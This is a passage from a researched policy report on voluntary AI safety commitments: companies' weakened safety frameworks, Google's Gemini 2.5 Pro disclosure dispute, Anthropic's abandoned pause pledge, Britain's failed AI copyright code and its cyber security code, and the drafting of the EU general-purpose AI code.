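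Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version partly used a number to define one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024, while the third refers to "historical rates". The second also named three internal councils that might review decisions, which the third replaces with an "appropriate governance function". When deciding whether to release a model, the company can now also consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.

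A company can have good reasons for such edits, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen, and it may keep stricter rules internally. Outsiders can't tell, because neither company explained the changes SaferAI identified. The edits still make the commitments harder to enforce, because a journalist can't show that a company broke its word if it only said what it might do.

TIME reported that SaferAI rated Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. The earlier ratings counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers, while the later ones counted only frameworks. This change may explain part of the drop, so the edits to the frameworks are better evidence of weakening than the scores are.

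### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest public accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no safety test results. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. She said Google would publish a model card, the document that normally describes such tests, when the model was ready for full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available days earlier to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

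Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. In that document, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of the government agencies and other parties that test each model.

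Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Its models went through "rigorous safety checks", a spokesperson said, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

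Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, bases its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on two clauses. The first requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and the clause sets no deadline for publishing the results, so PauseAI argues only that Google broke the clause's "spirit", which seems fair. The promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations has no deadline either.

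The second clause requires companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. PauseAI says Google explicitly violated this clause, because it did not disclose in its documents whether any government had tested the model and did not answer when Fortune's reporters asked in April. This is the stronger charge. Google's best defence would be that the clause refers to a company's "models and systems" in general and doesn't require a list of testers for each one, but Google has still explained very little if it won't say whether a government tested its most capable model.

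The timing of the institute's access is arguably more serious than the late paperwork, although the letter was written without knowledge of it. The testing agreed at Bletchley Park was meant to find problems before release. A government test that begins afterwards can still lead to fixes, but it can't affect the decision to release.

Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the end of August. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Nolan. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. Under the Seoul definition, any company can make the same argument about a model it releases that is slightly weaker than its best.

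Google faced no penalty, but the bad publicity had some effect. In August the company disclosed information it had not disclosed in April. It had promised to disclose this unprompted, but did so only after five months and pressure from sixty parliamentarians and a magazine.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The promise applied whatever other companies did, and it closely resembles the promise to stop that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit eight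 months later.

Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It mainly argued that pausing alone might make things worse. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The industry had not reached the consensus on the risks that the company had hoped for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

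In the new policy, Anthropic promises more disclosure instead of a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. A risk report doesn't stop a company from training a model, but the promise to publish one is easier to enforce in one respect, because anyone can see whether the report has appeared. The old promise depended on Anthropic's own judgement that its safeguards were inadequate.

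The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its retreat as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI developers worthless. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's index describes the remaining commitment as a promise to consider a pause, depending on competitors, and urges Anthropic to restore the original.

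Anthropic's argument has some merit. If nobody follows, a pause by one company reduces the total risk very little, and the company may lose its influence over how others behave. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, because its competitors were already racing when it made the promise. The argument also applies to almost any safety measure that takes time or money. A commitment that lapses when competitors press ahead offers the least protection during a race, when people would most want it.

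SaferAI points out that the previous version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capability level first, so the change was less sudden than it looked. Other developers had moved in the same direction. A reviewer for the index noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. SaferAI contrasts Anthropic's long explanation of its change with the unexplained edits by Google DeepMind and xAI.

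Under the Seoul text, a company that reaches its own threshold and can't reduce the risk is supposed to stop, even if its competitors don't. Yet Anthropic can probably claim to have complied. The text describes everything in its eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop, as an approach that may evolve if the company gives its reasons in public. On this reading, a company can withdraw the summit's most important promise by publishing an explanation. Only the broad outcomes are fixed, such as managing risks "effectively", and these are too general for anyone to prove a breach.

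METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of the policy since the change, the latest numbered 3.4. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements depend on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. Their position is in effect an argument for binding rules, since only governments could make so many companies stop together.

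### Reports to governments and the public

The G7 countries took a different route in October 2023, issuing a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the process that produced it. According to Fortune (2025), it contains a familiar promise to tell the public what advanced systems can do, what their limits are and which uses suit them. Critics accused Google of breaking this promise too when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

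Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code has a standard reporting form. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. Companies choose whether to answer, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. This solves one problem with the White House commitments, under which researchers had to search through whatever each company had published.

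Among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed substantive reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies had not either, but this does not count against them in the same way in the index because China is not in the G7. The three companies that filed reports have the highest overall grades and are also the only three that published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Like the White House pledges, this voluntary scheme has attracted the companies that already disclosed the most.

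The reports are the companies' own descriptions of what they do. Because they are published in a common format, outsiders can compare them, as an OECD study did in September 2025, but can't tell from them whether they are true. The scheme leaves that to public scrutiny, and readers can't inspect a company's security or repeat its tests. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem with its index and acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. For example, the index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on the company's own survey response.

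Governments know little more unless companies choose to tell them. Under the Seoul text, companies should share with their home governments, "as appropriate", what they can't share publicly. In its survey response, OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic has a reporting procedure with deadlines, but wrote it to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act.

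Companies have also agreed to share warnings with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared warnings or what kinds of incident were involved. Withholding this information may be sensible, since details of a vulnerability could help attackers, but without it nobody outside the Forum can tell whether the system works well or has handled only a single trivial report.

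The companies' pledges at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 were instead about sharing aggregated data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Neither pledge would have required Mistral or Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised for the previous year's summit.

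## What have Britain's own codes and working groups produced?

While brokering promises at the summits, Britain tried to produce two voluntary AI codes at home and succeeded with one. AI companies and copyright owners spent part of 2023 negotiating a code on the use of creative work to train AI, but never agreed on a text. In January 2025, officials published a code on the cyber security of AI, which a European standards body has since turned into a standard. There is no good evidence of how many AI developers follow it.

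### The copyright code that nobody agreed

Developers train large models on billions of texts, images and other works, many of them under copyright. Anyone who copies a protected work in Britain needs a licence unless an exception applies, and the exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. The government had scrapped earlier plans in this area after a backlash from the creative industries, according to Slaughter and May's *Code of practice on copyright and artificial intelligence*. In March 2023 it tried again, accepting a recommendation from Sir Patrick Vallance's review to clarify how intellectual property law applies to generative AI. Computer Weekly reported that the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which is in charge of copyright policy, would produce a code by the summer.

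The code was meant to be an exchange in which an AI company that committed to it could expect a rights holder to offer a reasonable licence, according to the law firm CMS. The White House pledges of the same year offered companies nothing so concrete. In *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), the IPO also warned that "legislation could be considered" if the parties did not agree on a code or adopt it.

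The group first met on 5 June 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM for the technology industry, and Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency for rights holders, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI* (2024). The IPO chaired the meetings, and officials from the culture department, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the competition regulator observed. The IPO chose the members in consultation with industry bodies, without an open call, which the Kluwer Copyright Blog criticised. Getty and Stability AI had not replied to the IPO's earlier consultation, and they were in litigation with each other when they joined the group. Creative Commons, Wikimedia UK and Research Libraries UK were among the signatories of an open letter about a separate concern, whether the code would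 let people analyse public and lawfully accessed data at all, as reported in National Technology News' *Open letter urges government to clarify whether public data will be used*.

The summer deadline slipped to the autumn. A minister told Parliament that the group had asked for more time to prepare a draft, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament. In December the IPO still hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to *UK government seeks AI copyright code conclusion in December* from Out-Law, a law firm's news service. Out-Law later understood that the full group had not met since 12 October. The IPO conceded that the discussions had "been challenging", and on 6 February 2024 the government confirmed that they had failed, according to the Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024).

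Both sides had little to lose by walking away. Rights holders wanted to control their work and be paid for it, and British law already let them refuse permission. A code could only weaken that right unless it also made the right easier to enforce. Developers wanted large amounts of data without legal risk, but which country's copyright law applies depends on where the copying happens. The large AI companies later told the government that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States, so they could do without a British licence for that training. Getty and Stability AI were also in court against each other, and either might win more there than from a compromise.

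The threat of legislation probably did little to help. Such a threat works best when a company knows that the law will be worse for it than the voluntary deal. Here nobody could tell which side a new law would favour, so each side could hope to do better in Parliament.

### Three more years without a settlement

In December 2024 the government opened a public consultation on four options. The table shows how much support each received, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

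| Option | Share of respondents preferring it |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 10% |
| Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 81% |
| Allow data mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Very few |
| Allow data mining unless the rights holder opts out | 3% |

The government itself preferred the opt-out. Many of the 11,520 responses repeated or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations, so the 81% doesn't measure public opinion. But the written answers show why a small group might have struggled to compromise. Rights holders wanted to register an opt-out once and have it bind everyone, wherever a copy of the work turned up. Developers wanted signals attached to a particular website, which their crawlers could read when collecting data. OpenAI feared that otherwise each new training run would start "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".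 Several developers opposed the opt-out altogether because they expected so many people to use it that the exception would be worthless.

The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Creative businesses wanted a legal duty on developers to reveal what they had trained on, since an owner who doesn't know about a copy can't charge for it or sue over it. Technology companies accepted transparency in principle but wanted high-level commitments led by industry.

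This argument reached Parliament in 2025, during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act. The resulting compromise required the government to publish a report (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). Ministers had nine months from the Act's passage on 19 June 2025 to do so (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They also had to publish an economic impact assessment. Two years after the working group first met, the new legal duties to report fell on the government, not on any AI company.

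The courts gave rights holders little help. In November 2025 the High Court ruled in Getty's case against Stability AI that a model trained abroad and brought into Britain could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a protected work. The court had no evidence that Stability AI's model did. DLA Piper (2026) noted that Getty's suit had lost many of its most interesting claims at trial and that any appeal was probably many months away.

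The UK government continued to convene working groups. In December 2025, three government bodies published terms of reference for a new one, the *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025). Ministers also engaged with members of Parliament through separate working groups. The technical groups provided advice for the government's report, which was a more modest task than negotiating a code.

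When the report appeared in March 2026, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out without choosing a replacement. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work, and acknowledged there was no consensus on how to proceed. The accompanying assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrated the likely costs and benefits. Fairhurst said the government had "essentially binned all of its options". The government proposed to work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data and labelling AI-generated content, and to leave licensing to the market. The disclosure practices may inform a future law, but for now they would be voluntary, much like the code that the group failed to write in 2023.

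Some rights holders licensed their work even without a code. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the UK government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. Independent record labels reported far fewer approaches. A code might have helped smaller businesses most, since large rights holders can negotiate with developers or sue them on their own.

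### A cyber security code that became a standard

The UK science department's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Each assigns tasks mainly to developers, to the organisations that run AI systems, or to those that control the data. The code does not cover academics who build systems purely for research.

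As in technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who follows the code, and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, developers shall publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and shall assess the security of every system before releasing it to users. They should use independent testers. An outsider could check some of these points quite easily, unlike most of the 2023 White House promises. Other requirements leave plenty of room for judgement, such as giving confidential model weights "proportionate" protection.

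Officials based the draft code on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. They then put the draft out for comment and held 12 workshops, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. At least 83% supported each of the draft's 12 principles.

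In response to the comments, officials cut back detailed testing requirements that some respondents found too prescriptive, but made releasing cryptographic hashes, which show whether someone has altered a file, a requirement rather than a recommendation. They also added the thirteenth principle, on disposal, and commissioned a guide to implementing the code. A minority wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately, but the government pointed to the support for its own plan. That support is a little less impressive than it looks, because companies that expect a code to cost them money have good reason to prefer a voluntary one.

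The government always meant the code to become a standard. It took the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 900 members, because industry has a key role there, the process is usually fast and the standards are free. ETSI finished a first version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in April 2025. It then consulted national standards bodies in over 30 European countries and upgraded the text to a full European Standard (ETSI's *A world first*, 2026). ETSI (2026) announced the new standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026, with the same structure of thirteen principles across five stages.

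A European Standard is not a law, and a company that ignores this one currently faces no penalty. ETSI hopes companies will use it to help meet the cyber security rules in the EU's AI Act, and experts who write the Act's own standards took part in the work. But the Estonian standards body's entry for the text, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it.

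### Does anyone follow it?

No published survey shows how many AI developers follow the code, or whether any changed their practices because of it. The closest evidence comes from companies that sell AI security services. Between November 2025 and January 2026, consultants questioned 50 of them for the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Of these companies, 92% had heard of the code. Half said they referred to it when creating or selling their services, but only 16% said they did so when dealing with clients.

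Knowing about security guidance is part of these companies' work, so their awareness of the code is weak evidence that developers, or hospitals using their products, also know about it. A company can also refer to a code without changing anything because of it. Providers that expected the code and its software counterpart to have a strong influence often said the codes reinforced what their services already did. The consultants concluded that the codes did more to confirm these providers' existing practice than to change it.

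A much larger official survey, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covered 2,112 businesses of all kinds. Among those using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, 24% had any practices for managing AI's cyber risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce them. The survey included questions about AI for the first time that year, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. It also measured awareness of two related codes, on software security and corporate governance, but not of the AI code. In June 2026 a minister answering a question about smaller businesses' preparedness cited the code, the standard and some pilot training workshops, but gave no adoption figures (UK Parliament, 2026).

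Weak demand may be part of the problem. During the government's consultation on the code, many organisations reported very little awareness of AI-specific security risks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*. When the consultants asked AI security companies what would encourage them to expand their services, 70% chose more demand from clients and 51% chose legislation.

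Clients and insurers could create that demand, as they seem to have done for Cyber Essentials, an older government-backed scheme. It is also voluntary, but it certifies organisations that meet its requirements. In the breaches survey, the share of large businesses holding a certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year, and the share that demanded one from their suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. Businesses said in interviews that clients asked for the certificate and that insurance could be very expensive without it. The sample of large businesses was small, but this explanation for the rise is plausible.

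The AI code doesn't yet offer anything like this. It says a company that uses an outside provider should make sure the provider follows the code too, but in June 2026 the government was still working with ETSI on a method for assessing whether a system meets the standard. Some respondents had asked the government to promote the code through its own purchasing, and it answered only that it was working with colleagues on procurement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the government went further with its code on corporate cyber governance, saying it might turn to legislation or procurement rules if few organisations adopted that code.

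### Why one effort produced a text and the other did not

The simplest difference is that the IPO needed companies with opposing interests to agree on a document, while the science department wrote the cyber code itself and asked for opinions. The 11% who objected could not block it. Because nobody had to sign the cyber code, it is weak evidence that working groups can reach agreement on difficult subjects.

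But the department also had an easier subject. A copyright licence moves money from a developer to a rights holder, so a better price for one is worse for the other. Security also costs money, and most organisations that answered a question about the cyber code expected financial or other effects, but much of that spending protects the company that pays for it. Companies could follow the cyber code without giving up a legal right, and security specialists had established methods, such as hiring testers to break into a system. On copyright, the parties did not agree on whether there should be an opt-out or how it should work technically.

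The plan for a standard helped too, because it gave companies a reason to comment carefully on a text that might later reach their customers in other countries. The copyright code would have been even more directly useful, as a way to obtain licences, but that was not enough to get the code agreed.

Companies could accept recording the sources of their training data far more easily than disclosing them. Under the cyber code, developers shall document where they got public training data, and the record should include the address of each web page and the time they copied it. The record is meant for tracing poisoned data after an attack, and developers can keep it largely to themselves. Rights holders had been asking for much the same information, but they wanted to see it so that they could demand payment.

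## Who wrote the EU code for general-purpose AI, and how did it change?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code, after four rounds of comments from companies, campaigners, academics and rights holders. Between the first draft and the final text, the experts dropped some duties that AI companies disliked and tightened others. The companies had much better access to the drafters than anyone else, which probably helped them, but they did not get everything they asked for.

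### From the AI Act to the final text

Unlike the members of Britain's copyright group, the EU's drafters could decide the wording themselves, and they had a statute to work from. The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, called for the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect.

The AI Office began with a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt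 with systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern themselves. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reported that nearly a thousand stakeholders could join the meetings.

In each round the chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing and in meetings, and the chairs rewrote the text. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, was mostly an outline and left open basic questions, such as when outside testing is appropriate. The chairs received 354 responses to it and 336 to the second draft, which they published in December.

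The third draft came out in March 2025, nearly a month late. It dropped the "key performance indicators" that the chairs had planned to use as evidence that a company was keeping each commitment. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had moved some of these indicators into the copyright measures.

The chairs then missed the May deadline. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) blames the delay on pushback from several stakeholders. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights in copyright law. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties took effect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

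### What the three chapters ask of a company

Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form about each model and keeps it up to date. The company also gives relevant information to businesses that build products on the model, and to the AI Office on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. In the first draft, the chairs listed details such as the model's design, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

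The copyright chapter relies on an EU rule that lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. Britain considered a similar rule and then dropped it. A signatory writes a copyright policy and names people to carry it out. Its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not get around paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. The signatory also takes steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and handles complaints from rights holders.

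The safety and security chapter is by far the longest, but the chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chairs. Under the chapter, a company first writes a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

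The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but it has to justify them to the AI Office. It must send the office the full framework within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model by the time of release. If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must report it within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach and ten for a death.

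Every new version of a framework must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no reasons when they weakened their frameworks in 2025. But the public may not see the list, because companies have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What weakened, what strengthened and what stayed

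The table compares the first draft with the final text.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every company must assess | Six | Four | Weaker |
| Search for other systemic risks | Optional | Required | Stronger |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, undefined | Required, with two exceptions | Stronger |
| Going ahead despite a high risk | Possible with a cost-benefit analysis | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Stronger |
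| Public safety documents | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |
| Opt-outs in robots.txt | Crawlers must obey | Crawlers must obey | None |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Companies must obey recognised ones | Stronger |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright checks before signing a contract | No measure | Weaker |
| Copyright complaints | Encouragement to accept them | Duty to accept and act on them | Stronger |
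| Search results for sites that opt out | Duty not to harm them | Encouragement not to harm them | Weaker |

The basic design of the safety chapter stayed the same in every round of drafting. From the start, the chairs wanted companies to adopt a framework, report on each model and update that report about every six months.

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. It said companies "may" look for others. The second draft split the list into systemic risks and a weaker category of additional risks for consideration. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination into the weaker category.

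The final text names four risks that every company must assess. Discrimination is not among them, and automated research appears only as a possible cause of loss of control. This poorly captures the original worry that AI could speed up its own development in unpredictable ways even with people in charge. The manipulation heading is also narrower, covering the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour, whereas the first draft mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media.

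But companies must now also search for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. This is stricter than the first draft, which said "may". Each company still decides which of these risks its model poses. A risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a company can easily argue that discrimination doesn't count because much weaker models discriminate too.

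**Outside evaluators.** Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, as appropriate. The final text makes outside testing the default for each systemic risk and defines independence, partly as not depending financially on the company. The suggested minimum for most tests is 20 business days. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, a protection that SaferAI found in none of the twelve company frameworks it studied.

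The first of the two exceptions covers a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". Any model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the code's assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception will rarely help a company with its most capable new model, but the second could. A company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none may release the model anyway, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty and explains this to the AI Office. A shortage of evaluators would therefore reduce the duty to use them to a duty to look for them.

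Companies also got more time to submit their model reports. The first draft would have required them to send each report to the AI Office before deciding on a release. Now they can send it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim report and the office believes they are acting in good faith.

The biggest loss for rights holders during drafting was the requirement to check datasets obtained from third parties. The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a company signed a contract for a dataset. Taylor Wessing's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) noted that the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The final text has no such measure. Most of the remaining copyright duties apply to web crawling, so a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated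 books may breach copyright law without breaching the code's rules on piracy.

Elsewhere the chapter became firmer between March and July. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers off piracy sites and "best efforts" to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt. The final version, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, removes both qualifiers. But its crawler commitment covers only piracy sites that European courts or authorities have recognised, and Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* asks whether other piracy sites will escape it. The other opt-out methods must come from a standards body or win general agreement in talks that include AI companies, which gives those companies some power to delay them.

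Signatories to the final code commit to making public which crawlers they use and how these respond to opt-outs. The third draft had reduced this duty to an example of what a company might do. For a company's copyright policy, the final code only encourages publication of a summary. COMMUNIA wrote that the final text had dropped all commitments to public disclosure, which is true of copyright policies but not of crawlers.

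### Did industry capture the process?

*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, makes the most detailed case that developers of large models had privileged access to the drafting. It draws on insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. The developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations were not admitted to these workshops and, according to the report's sources, never received the promised minutes.

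In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible. The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had commercial ties to model developers. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Sources told the group that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, but there is no evidence that the consultants slanted the comments.

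Unequal access doesn't prove influence, so changes to particular provisions matter more. The two best examples of the text changing as companies wanted concern discrimination and copyright. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to make discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. Both also objected to the copyright checks on datasets, which the chairs first weakened and then deleted.

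Each change has another possible explanation. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the chairs called this the core of the definition, so they had a legal reason to treat discrimination differently from nuclear weapons. COMMUNIA reports that, according to one chair, all categories of stakeholders had criticised the measure on datasets. Some critics presumably thought it too weak, which makes deleting it an odd response, but the companies were not the only ones who disliked the draft.

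Corporate Europe Observatory also overstates one change. It says the third draft replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. That draft contained both, although it exempted open-source models from the ban. The group published its report in April 2025, before the chairs restored some of the firmer copyright language.

Rights holders objected to the procedure as much as to the text. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council's secretary general asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and instead wrote down names from the screen to find allies. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

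In March 2025, a group of members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act, which they called dangerous and undemocratic (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). In July, five members alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that cut public transparency and weakened the provisions on risk (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They wrote that most model developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar charge in June, that a few leading American companies had privileged access (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

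This late access is arguably more troubling than the workshops. Drafters write a better code if they meet developers, who know best what is feasible. Showing a nearly finished text to the companies it will govern, but not to the legislators who passed the Act, is much harder to justify. Yet one of the five, Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also said members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft.

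The companies made the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the membership, but Google didn't account for the workshops. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the code.

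Even after the final text appeared, the trade group CCIA Europe complained in a press release, quoted by Andrews, that it went beyond the Act. The group conceded that the safety measures were more streamlined but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. The wording on both did become firmer across the drafts, as it did in other places.

The chairs described the drafting as a collaboration among hundreds of participants and openly listed the provider workshops as part of it. In their closing statement they wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some outsiders applauded the process for its inclusiveness but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers.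 Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the process a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

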